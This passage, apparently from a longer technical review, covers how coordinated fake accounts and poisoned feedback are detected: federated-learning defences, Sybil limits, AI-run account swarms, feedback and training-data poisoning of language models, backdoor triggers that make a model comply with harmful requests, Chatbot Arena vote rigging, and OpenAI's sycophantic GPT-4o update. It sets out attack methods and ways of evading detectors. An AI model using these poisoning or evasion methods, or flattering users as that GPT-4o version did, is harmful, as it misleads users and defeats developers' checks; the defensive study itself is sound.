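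Attackers can also use each account less. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is susceptible to this tactic. It describes a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which three million fake accounts followed only 20 customers. Even if every account had followed all 20, the unweighted score would have been only about 20, compared with 1,400 for the Twitter block. An operator who knows what to look for could still find the campaign, because few honest groups of that size share such a narrow interest.

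Businesses also need to be able to search for fraudulent groups within seconds in networks with billions of connections, according to *Dupin* (2025), a technical report written with Grab, a payment and food delivery company in Southeast Asia.

### Model updates that are too alike

In *federated learning*, the operator doesn't see the users' data. Each phone trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, called an update. The server averages the updates.

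Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show how easily fake participants can take over this process. They trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each of whom held all the images of one digit. When one fake participant joined and labelled images of the digit 1 as 7, the final model read 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misread 96%. The two attackers outnumbered the only honest participant who had images of the digit 1, and adding more honest participants with other digits would not have helped.

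The defence that Fung and colleagues propose, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too alike. In its full form, it works as follows:

1. Add up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. Compare the direction of these totals for each pair, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.
3. Note each participant's highest similarity to any other.
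4. Reduce the similarity between two participants for the one whose own highest value is lower, since an honest participant may happen to resemble a group of fakes.
5. Turn the results into weights between 0 and 1, then combine the weighted updates.

At the setting used in the tests, the weight formula gives no influence to a participant with a similarity above about 0.62 and full influence to one below about 0.38, assuming at least one participant is unlike everyone else. FoolsGold compares the directions of updates and ignores their lengths because an attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction weakens the attack.

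FoolsGold withstood an attack by 990 fake participants when only ten were honest. In other tests with five fake participants, Fung and colleagues varied how much the participants' data overlapped, and the attack never succeeded on more than 1% of its targets. An earlier defence, Multi-Krum, discards the updates that are furthest from the others and fails once more than a third of the participants are fake. When honest participants have very different data, Multi-Krum can discard their updates and keep the fake ones, which are close together.

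FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, who resembles no other participant. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence like Multi-Krum, and in their test the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group that were attacking at the same time. FoolsGold can also penalise honest participants who resemble each other. In one test on network intrusion data, it mistook an honest participant for a colluder with the attacker and penalised it.

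Informed attackers can also disguise the updates from two fake participants by adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other, which makes the updates look different without changing their sum. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parts of the model that matter most for its predictions. Another option is to hold back poisoned updates whenever they become too similar. With a very cautious similarity limit of 0.01, attackers needed at least ten fake participants, rather than just over one, for each honest participant who held the relevant data. An attacker who can create accounts freely can still meet that requirement.

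The server must also see every individual update, which rules out privacy techniques that reveal only the total. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirms that FoolsGold resists fake participants much better than plain averaging, but notes that FoolsGold has to compare every pair of updates. For a million phones, that means about 500 billion comparisons, as in the shop example.

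### Limiting the number of fake accounts

Operators would rather prevent fake accounts than search for them afterwards. Researchers use the term *Sybils* for multiple identities controlled by one party. Douceur (2002) showed that no system can rule them out unless a trusted authority vouches for people's identities or the system relies on assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

An operator knows a stranger on the network only through the messages that arrive. The operator can require each new identity to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, but someone with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as a hundred users. Unless the operator tests everyone at once, a single computer can solve the puzzles one after another for any number of identities. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because enough fake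 members can vouch for other fakes.

Puzzles and similar requirements can still make fake accounts more expensive. Fung and colleagues mention proof of work, which makes participants solve puzzles, and proof of stake, which weights participants by the value of what they have invested in the system. Both favour rich attackers over poor honest users.

Another group of defences uses friendships. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to one another, but needs real people's cooperation to connect them to the rest of the network. Hooi and colleagues explain that SybilGuard and SybilLimit use *random walks*, which move from an account to one of its friends, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. SybilRank starts from accounts that the operator trusts and spreads trust along friendships for a limited number of steps. It then ranks accounts by the trust they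 receive relative to their number of friends.

Suppose 100,000 honest people have 20 friends each, and an attacker's 100,000 fake accounts have formed 1,000 friendships with them. The honest accounts have about two million connections, so a random walk that starts among them has about a 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.05%, chance of crossing to the fake accounts at each step. After 12 steps, at most about 0.6% of walks have crossed. If the operator distributes trust this way, the average fake account receives less than a hundredth of what the average honest one does.

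The defence weakens as fake accounts befriend real people. If each fake account persuades one real person to accept a friend request, there are 100,000 such friendships, and up to 44% of the walks cross over within 12 steps. Hijacked accounts have their owners' real friends from the start. The defence can also mistake honest people for fakes, because a small community with few outside friends is hard to tell apart from a fake region. Many operators have no friendship network to analyse. Hooi and colleagues note that these defences need a separate record of who trusts whom, which a shop doesn't get from its reviews.

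*Proof of personhood* addresses the problem at registration. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for example by meeting them, checking an identity document or scanning their iris, and gives each person one credential. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing who they are. The website always receives the same code for that person, so they cannot register twice. Other websites receive different codes, so the sites cannot combine their records.

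The issuer is the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, and the scheme depends on how well it checks people. People can sell or lend their credentials, or let software run their accounts. Those who lack documents or refuse a scan may be shut out. The credential also limits only how many accounts each person can have, so it would not have stopped thousands of real people from each giving CNN's app one star in 2017.

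### Accounts run by language models

Copied text and simultaneous posts have often exposed coordinated accounts, partly because varying the wording and timing takes people time. Language models can vary both with little human effort. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One person could run thousands of these accounts. They could evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar activity, for example by posting at irregular times and using each community's slang.

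This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They also cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which predates such models. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome some of the limits of manual campaigns. They recommend that platforms monitor constantly for unusual coordination and submit to public audits, but they expect attackers to respond by imitating the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

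Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, cite earlier reports of networks of automated accounts that post text from language models. To test whether detectors can find such networks, they planted fake campaigns in real data from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for every channel as cover, plus one or four posts that spread an invented claim.

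The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing) of five detectors:

| What the detector compares | Successful against | AUC | Weaker when | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the claim | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posts within five minutes of a set time | 0.95–0.97 | The campaign spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
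| The same web link within an hour | Posts with a common link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | No better than chance |
| Similar wording within six hours | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Claims are vague and name nobody | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One post a day, with vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

With a language model, attackers can reword posts, spread them out and drop links with almost no effort, and these tactics completely defeated the first three detectors. The detector that compares meaning did much better. It converts each English or Russian post into a list of numbers that reflects what the post is about, and it found mixed-language campaigns as easily as single-language ones. So varied wording alone does not hide a coordinated group that repeats its message often enough.

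The quiet campaigns were harder to find than one would expect from their AUC. In the hardest test, ten fake channels each restated a vague claim once a day in their own style, and the AUC was 0.87. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none of the fake ones. To catch eight of the ten, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 32.

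The false positives were also uneven across groups of channels. In that test, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that promote alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war of June 2025, the detector that compares wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels, their exact rates mean little, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the likely cause of the false positives is that channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state produce similar posts without any secret campaign.

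These campaigns were synthetic, and their channels had only two weeks of history. Real attackers may use older accounts, change tactics when a detector catches them, or mix human and automated posts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many bot detectors get inflated scores because researchers compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing them with honest users who post just as often, and testing on later data and other platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test is stronger in this respect than others often are, because it used real channels that were covering the same events.

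Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model wrote the honest channels' posts as well. Every detector failed in the simulation, including the one that compares meaning, whose AUC fell to about 0.6. The simulated honest channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, and their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of real channels. The fake channels also posted more cover material than before, which may explain part of the failure. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could become more like the simulation as more people write with language models, though they did not measure whether this is happening.

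In some runs of the simulation, honest channels could read the campaign's posts, and some began to repeat its claims in their own words. When the campaign's posts were reworded, the detector flagged 64 to 66 honest channels per run, and 11 of them had done nothing except pick up the claim.

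## Language models trained on user ratings and web text

A language model can pick up a false claim in much the same way as those honest channels did, and outsiders can supply one in two ways. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anybody can publish. Later, many developers let users rate the chatbot's answers and train the model to give more answers like the ones users approved.

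Ratings leave a better record of who supplied them than web text does. When a user clicks thumbs-up, the company can store the account, the time, the user's message (the *prompt*), the answer and the vote. It can then check the account's history and compare the account with others. But training needs only the prompt, the answer and the vote. If the company deletes the account names before anyone has looked for patterns, it can't distinguish 200 votes by one attacker from one vote each by 200 people.

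For a web page, the developer usually has the text, the address and the date it was copied. The address identifies a site, which may be a forum with a million authors or one of a hundred sites with the same owner. The address doesn't show where the site got its text. Once other sites have copied a false story, the developer may never see the page where it first appeared.

### Teaching a model about an invented animal

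An attacker who can only rate a model's answers cannot write the false ones directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a way around this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true reply and a false one, then votes the false reply up and the true one down. This works best if the model gives the false reply about half the time, because the attacker needs some false replies to vote for, and training can hardly raise the likelihood of a reply the model already always gives. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false reply in 43% of trials, and the two smaller models used in the training experiments gave it in 47% and 68%.

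Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that learns from single up and down votes. For each rated answer it calculates

*r* = ln(*p*/*p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the probability of that answer before training and *p* is its probability now. An answer that has become twice as likely has an *r* of 0.69. Training raises *r* for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down.

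In the main test, Hillel and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker trying to make the model treat an invented animal as real supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The model had 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training changes, which is small for a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers asked the model about the animal without the instruction to choose at random. In questions with one true and one false option, the model's share of false choices rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the attacker had also included the plain question in each prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall quality would not have noticed the attack.

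The model picked the false option 51% of the time, about as often as chance would, so it had stopped preferring the truth but had not adopted the falsehood. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. They got false answers 16% of the time only by poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and no ordinary user supplies half of a company's feedback.

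| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure choice in two-option questions | Same in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, prompts and votes only | 51–65% | No effect at this volume |
| Invented animal, attacker writes the training examples | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | 81% | No effect at this volume |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, different training method (DPO) | 11% | 5% |

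(All rows are for 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.)

DPO, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes, is also commonly used. Hillel and colleagues call its results comparable to KTO's, but DPO's figures are far lower, so a company's exposure may depend a good deal on its training method.

Insecure code was the exception among the open-ended tests. The attacker voted for code that connects to a website without verifying the site's identity, and afterwards the model wrote such code in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model had already learned the pattern, so training only had to make it more common. An attacker who can only vote may therefore be more dangerous when promoting a harmful pattern the model has already learned than when trying to teach it an invented fact.

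Adding honest feedback helped surprisingly little. In the test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. The researchers attribute this to votes on unrelated answers not counteracting the attacker's votes. Hardly anyone except the attacker rates answers about the targeted subject, much as honest examples of wine offers were scarce in Kearns and Li's proof.

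The experiments measured what the attack achieves and not how easily a company could notice it. But the attack should leave several traces in the company's records:

- The false claim appears in the user's prompt before it appears in the answer.
- The votes follow the claim exactly, up when it is present and down when it is absent.
- Many prompts concern a subject that almost nobody else asks about.
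- One account casts far more votes than usual.

The attacker can remove the last trace by using 200 accounts. Varying the wording of the prompts costs nothing either, since a mixture of wordings worked at least as well as a single one. The claim itself still has to recur, however, so a detector that compares meaning, like the most successful one in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's tests, has something to find. A company could also refuse to train on votes for answers that mostly repeat the prompt, though it would then lose honest ratings of proofreading and similar work. (Other proposals change the training method so that strategic raters gain less by lying.)

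The insecure code would be harder to police. A beginner may well give a thumbs-up to code that skips a security check, because the code runs and the version with the check produced an error. That vote is sincere, but it trains the model to write insecure code just as an attacker's vote would.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through training text and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection of training text.

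Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. A model that learns this backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

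The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, an attacker would have needed more than 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

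The pattern held in other tests. A second backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. A third, planted during *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this attack.

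A likely reason is that the trigger phrase never appears in the other 260 billion tokens, which are clean text, so nothing in them contradicts what the attacker's text trains the model to write after it. A false statement about a famous politician would conflict with thousands of accurate pages. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat a false story about a well-known subject.

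The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading chatbots are widely thought to be much larger. The backdoors taught simple behaviours, and a more complex one might need more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that makes a chatbot safe and helpful, and the earlier studies they cite give no clear answer. In their own tests, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that switched languages. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. A check for high perplexity should catch gibberish but would do little against well-written poison.

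Finding so few documents would still be hard. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest collection holds about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would still flag 260,000 clean documents, about a thousand for every poisoned one. Spectral signatures offer no useful guarantee here either, because Tran and colleagues' formula would require examples this rare to lie about 2,500σ from the rest.

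The developer can at least delete all the flagged documents, since losing 0.1% of the text does little harm unless the loss is concentrated in one language or subject. Wrongly suspending 0.1% of a website's users would be more serious. But nobody could read 260,000 documents to work out which ones an attacker had planted, or who the attacker was.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings of language models also rely on user votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each language model a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)),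 or 64%, of its comparisons with the other.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that hiding models' names, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, gives little protection. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a model by the words it uses, and with well-chosen prompts these were right more than 95% of the time for most models. An attacker can use such a classifier to vote for a chosen model whenever it appears. In simulations based on the site's real voting records, it took 3,127 votes to lift the fifth-ranked model to first place and 381 to lift another from 129th to 125th.

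The attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes, because the chosen model takes part in only one or two comparisons out of a hundred. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, and this gives the site a chance to make the attack expensive. Huang and colleagues put the total cost at

(*N*/*m*, rounded up) × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the classifier,

where *N* is the number of actions and *m* is the number that the site allows per account. Without any defences, one account is enough, and the main expense is about $440 for the classifier. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts.

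Another proposal was to discount repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or some $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. However, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, built a single classifier for 25 models that also works on new prompts. In a small test with answers from the real site, it recognised three models in 73% to 100% of cases when the prompts were new. The defence may therefore cost attackers much less than estimated.

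Huang and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a user's votes fit the public's. It works as follows:

1. From past votes, estimate the probability that an ordinary user would cast each of this user's votes.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood *L* of the whole record.
3. Calculate *T* = −2 ln *L*, which is larger for more unusual records.
4. Simulate many ordinary users and find the share whose *T* is at least as large.
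5. Flag the user if that share is below 1%.

Suppose a user votes on ten pairs of models, and in each pair the public prefers one model 80% of the time. If the user sides with the public eight times, *L* is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067, and *T* is 10.0. If the user sides with the public only three times, *T* is 23.9. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated users would score that high, so the test flags the account.

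The test assumes that honest users like the same models. Someone who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones could fail it after enough votes. Even if everyone had the same taste, up to 1% of honest users would fail by chance. An attacker can pass by using the public ranking to vote with the majority whenever the model they are targeting isn't involved.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly falsified ranking to catch attackers who copy it. Someone who votes according to the false order would stand out from people who judge the answers themselves. Falsifying the ranking more makes attackers easier to detect but makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

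Min and colleagues found that an attacker can cheat more efficiently by also rigging votes between other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. For example, if the model ranked just above the attacker's owes its score largely to wins over a third model, votes against the third model make those wins count for less and lower the rival's score. In an idealised simulation, adding 20,000 rigged votes to about 1.5 million real ones raised the attacker's model by roughly ten places, compared with four when the attacker rigged only votes involving that model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was five places for an attacker with access to past votes and three for one who saw only the public scores.

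They then tried several defences:

- Suspending users who keep giving the same non-committal vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. An attacker can avoid this by voting at random instead.
- Huang and colleagues' test detected one of the two efficient strategies until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The other strategy was hard to detect from the start.
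- Discarding votes against a model that should win more than 70% of the time still left the efficient strategies with gains of six or seven places.

The last defence also distorts the honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every honest vote for the weaker one, so the stronger model appears to win every time.

All of these attacks were simulated. Both teams warned the site in 2024, and in early 2025 its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on the number of actions and some detection of malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots.

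The rules Arena has published since then cover openness in more detail than screening. Under its *FAQ*, people may submit as many votes as they like, but only votes on unnamed models count. The policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking and commits Arena to publishing its ranking code and part of the data. It doesn't describe how the site checks voters, perhaps because a description would help attackers. Openness can also help attackers, since Min and colleagues' strongest strategy relies on published voting records.

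Votes on the site can also influence training. Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models. It first removes personal information, which protects users' privacy but may leave a company that trains on the data unable to check who cast the votes.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions no rigged votes in its entries from April to October 2026. On 12 May 2026, however, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and it corrected two biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. No attacker caused these biases, but honest users shared them, so collecting more of the same votes would not have removed them.

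### An update that users liked

OpenAI ran into a more serious bias of this kind in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

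OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, automatic scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that votes "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so votes were probably only part of the cause.

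The account mentions no attacker, and what happened can be explained without one. Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two answers 52% of the time. In a million independent votes, the flattering answers would lead by 40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1,000. Collecting more votes would make the lead more certain. Checking the voters' user accounts would not help, because the voters have honest records, act separately and report their preferences accurately. The votes measure whether people liked an answer when they read it, but OpenAI also wanted to know whether the answer was good for them.

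Users' reactions misled OpenAI a second time, during testing. Before a release, the company gives the new version to a small group and compares their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users. This comparison and most of the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the new version because users had responded well. A bias that affects both the training data and the test data can go unnoticed.

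OpenAI lacked evidence that did not depend on users' immediate approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. Tests of the model's behaviour would also help against attackers, because they examine what the model has learned regardless of who taught it.

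### The Pravda network

People can disagree about whether web text was meant to mislead a language model. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Yet it seems to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

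In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network might be publishing articles so that developers would train chatbots on them or chatbots would find them when searching the web. The group called this "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, which the group's members wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, a result that attracted wide attention, including coverage in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

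Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. UTS (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute such references to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Journalists seldom write about a made-up event in a small town, so a chatbot that searches for it may find only the sites that made the claim.

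The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard started from stories that the Pravda network was known to have spread, and it tested more chatbots. Timing may matter as well. NewsGuard asked whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. The same question produced no references to the Pravda network in Alyukov and colleagues' test, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. When UTS informally repeated this question and one other, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. But by then, fact-checks and news reports, including coverage of NewsGuard's own study, may have supplied information that was missing earlier, so a later test can't establish what the chatbots would have answered in March 2025.

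The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would be more likely to succeed with subjects that nobody else covers, known as data voids. Lawfare argues that some false stories reach chatbots as a side effect of spreading across the web, and others through deliberate attempts. The network's websites are plainly coordinated, since they republish material from the same sources on a huge scale. Their purpose is harder to establish, and so is their effect on what models learn. Souly and colleagues' result can't establish that effect, because it concerns a trigger that appears nowhere else, not a claim that competes with other accounts.

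Testing a chatbot with web search switched off would help show where it got a false story. If it repeats the story only when it can search, it probably learned nothing from the network during training. The operator can see the page's address and exclude all 150 of the network's sites from future searches. If the chatbot repeats the story without searching, the claim probably came from its training text, and the answer gives no reliable clue to the source.

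Blocking the sites would not solve the whole problem in either case, because they copy their material from elsewhere and other sites can copy it from them. Lawfare describes false stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, that pass through so many outlets that they eventually appear in ordinary search results. In a data void, the chatbot would still have no good pages to use after the bad ones were removed, so it would need to tell the user that it found no reliable source, whether or not anyone planted the false story on purpose.

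## Telling an attacker from an honest dissenter

An operator who wants to discard some users' votes has to decide which users to believe, and the votes alone may not be enough to tell. A chatbot, by contrast, can tell its users that it found no reliable source for a story without determining who planted it.

### Three groups that look the same

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies an operator who asks many people to rate items in order to find the best ones. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, attackers can copy the reliable raters' behaviour with the items shuffled, and the operator then can't tell from the ratings which group is honest.

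Suppose 300 people vote on whether six videos are good. Videos A and B are good and the rest are bad. A hundred honest raters each get any video right 90% of the time. An attacker controls the other 200 accounts and splits them into two groups of 100. One group votes as honest raters would if C and D were the good videos, including the 10% of slips, and the other votes as if E and F were. On average, the videos get these numbers of "good" votes:

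| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's accounts, for C and D | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's accounts, for E and F | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Total out of 300 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The majority calls all six videos bad. Comparing the accounts doesn't help either, because two members of the same group agree on 82% of the videos and two members of different groups agree on 39%, whichever groups they come from. If each group is equally likely to be the honest one, no method that uses only these votes can pick it more than a third of the time.

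If 160 of the 300 raters had been honest, the attacker could not have built another group as large, and the operator could have trusted the largest group. That rule fails when fewer than half the raters are honest. If the attacker had kept all 200 accounts together, they would have been the largest group.

The people who prefer C and D may be honest viewers with a different taste rather than attackers, and the numbers in the table would be the same.

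### Judging a few items oneself

Steinhardt and colleagues solve this by having the operator watch a few of the videos. If A is good, only the first group can be right. If A is bad, the operator watches C to find out which of the other two groups is right. Two judgements are enough here, provided the operator makes no mistakes and can see who belongs to which group.

On a real site, each person rates a handful of items out of thousands, so two raters seldom have any in common and the groups are hard to see. The full method therefore works as follows:

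1. Give each rater a few items chosen at random.
2. For every rater, estimate which items that person would put in the top share β (beta) if they rated everything. Require these lists to follow only a few distinct patterns.
3. Rate a random sample of items oneself, after everyone else has finished.
4. Keep the lists that score best on this sample, as many as there should be reliable raters.
5. Combine them into one final list.

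The second step works because reliable raters roughly agree, so their lists should be nearly identical. If they make up a share α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or three when α is a third. The operator therefore has few candidates to check, however large the site is. The operator rates the sampled items last, so attackers can't learn to recognise them, as they can when an operator reuses check items. All lists have the same length, so an account can't gain influence by giving half of all items the top rating.

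Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this works with very little honest input. Their result assumes that quality runs from 0 to 1 and that there are as many items as raters. If each rater judges about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the operator judges about ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²), then with 99% probability the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones. Neither number grows with the size of the site.

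Both numbers omit a constant factor and can be very large. If a third of the raters are reliable and the operator wants the top 10% of items with a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give 2.7 million ratings per rater and about 5,700 for the operator. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' number is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but its formulas are not suitable for planning a rating scheme.

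It also rests on two assumptions about the reliable raters, while the others may collude as much as they like. One is that reliable raters err independently, which real people do only approximately. The other is that they roughly agree with the operator. Whenever the operator rates item *a* at least as high as item *b*, each reliable rater must satisfy

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ≤ *L* × (*A*(*a*) − *A*(*b*)) + ε₀,

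where *r* is the operator's rating, *A* is the rating that the rater gives on average, and *L* and ε₀ say how loose the agreement may be. For example, a rater who matches the operator's yes-or-no verdicts 60% of the time gives good items 0.6 and bad ones 0.4 on average. The operator's gap of 1 is five times the rater's gap of 0.2, so *L* is 5. The guaranteed loss then rises from ε to (*L* + 1)ε + ε₀, or six times ε if ε₀ is zero. A harsh rater can still count as reliable, because only differences between items matter.

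A dissenter can't. Someone who sincerely prefers C to A, when the operator clearly prefers A, breaks the condition, and Steinhardt and colleagues write of such raters that "it is not clear that they should even be called reliable". If 100 honest viewers like C and D best, the method discards them along with the attacker's accounts, and the theorem counts this as a success. What the method finds is the group that shares the operator's judgement. For deciding whether a message is a bank fraud, that is probably the right group. For gray mail or political comments, it makes the operator's taste the standard of honesty. (Some later methods instead guarantee a good result for every sufficiently large honest group.)

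### Participants with unusual data

The same problem arises in federated learning, where the server receives only the participants' updates. A strange update may come from an attacker or from the only participant with a rare kind of data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that this ambiguity causes an error no training method can avoid.

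Their proof, much like Kearns and Li's, uses two situations that look identical to the server. For example, 100 phones might train a model that is a single number, *x*. The data on 90 phones fit best at *x* = 0 and the data on the other ten at *x* = 10, and each phone's error is half the squared distance from its best value. If all the phones are honest, the average error is lowest at *x* = 1. If the ten are saboteurs pretending to have such data, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases and has to choose one value. Choosing 0.5 adds 0.125 to the lowest possible error in either case, while choosing 0 or 1 adds nothing in one case and 0.5 in the other.

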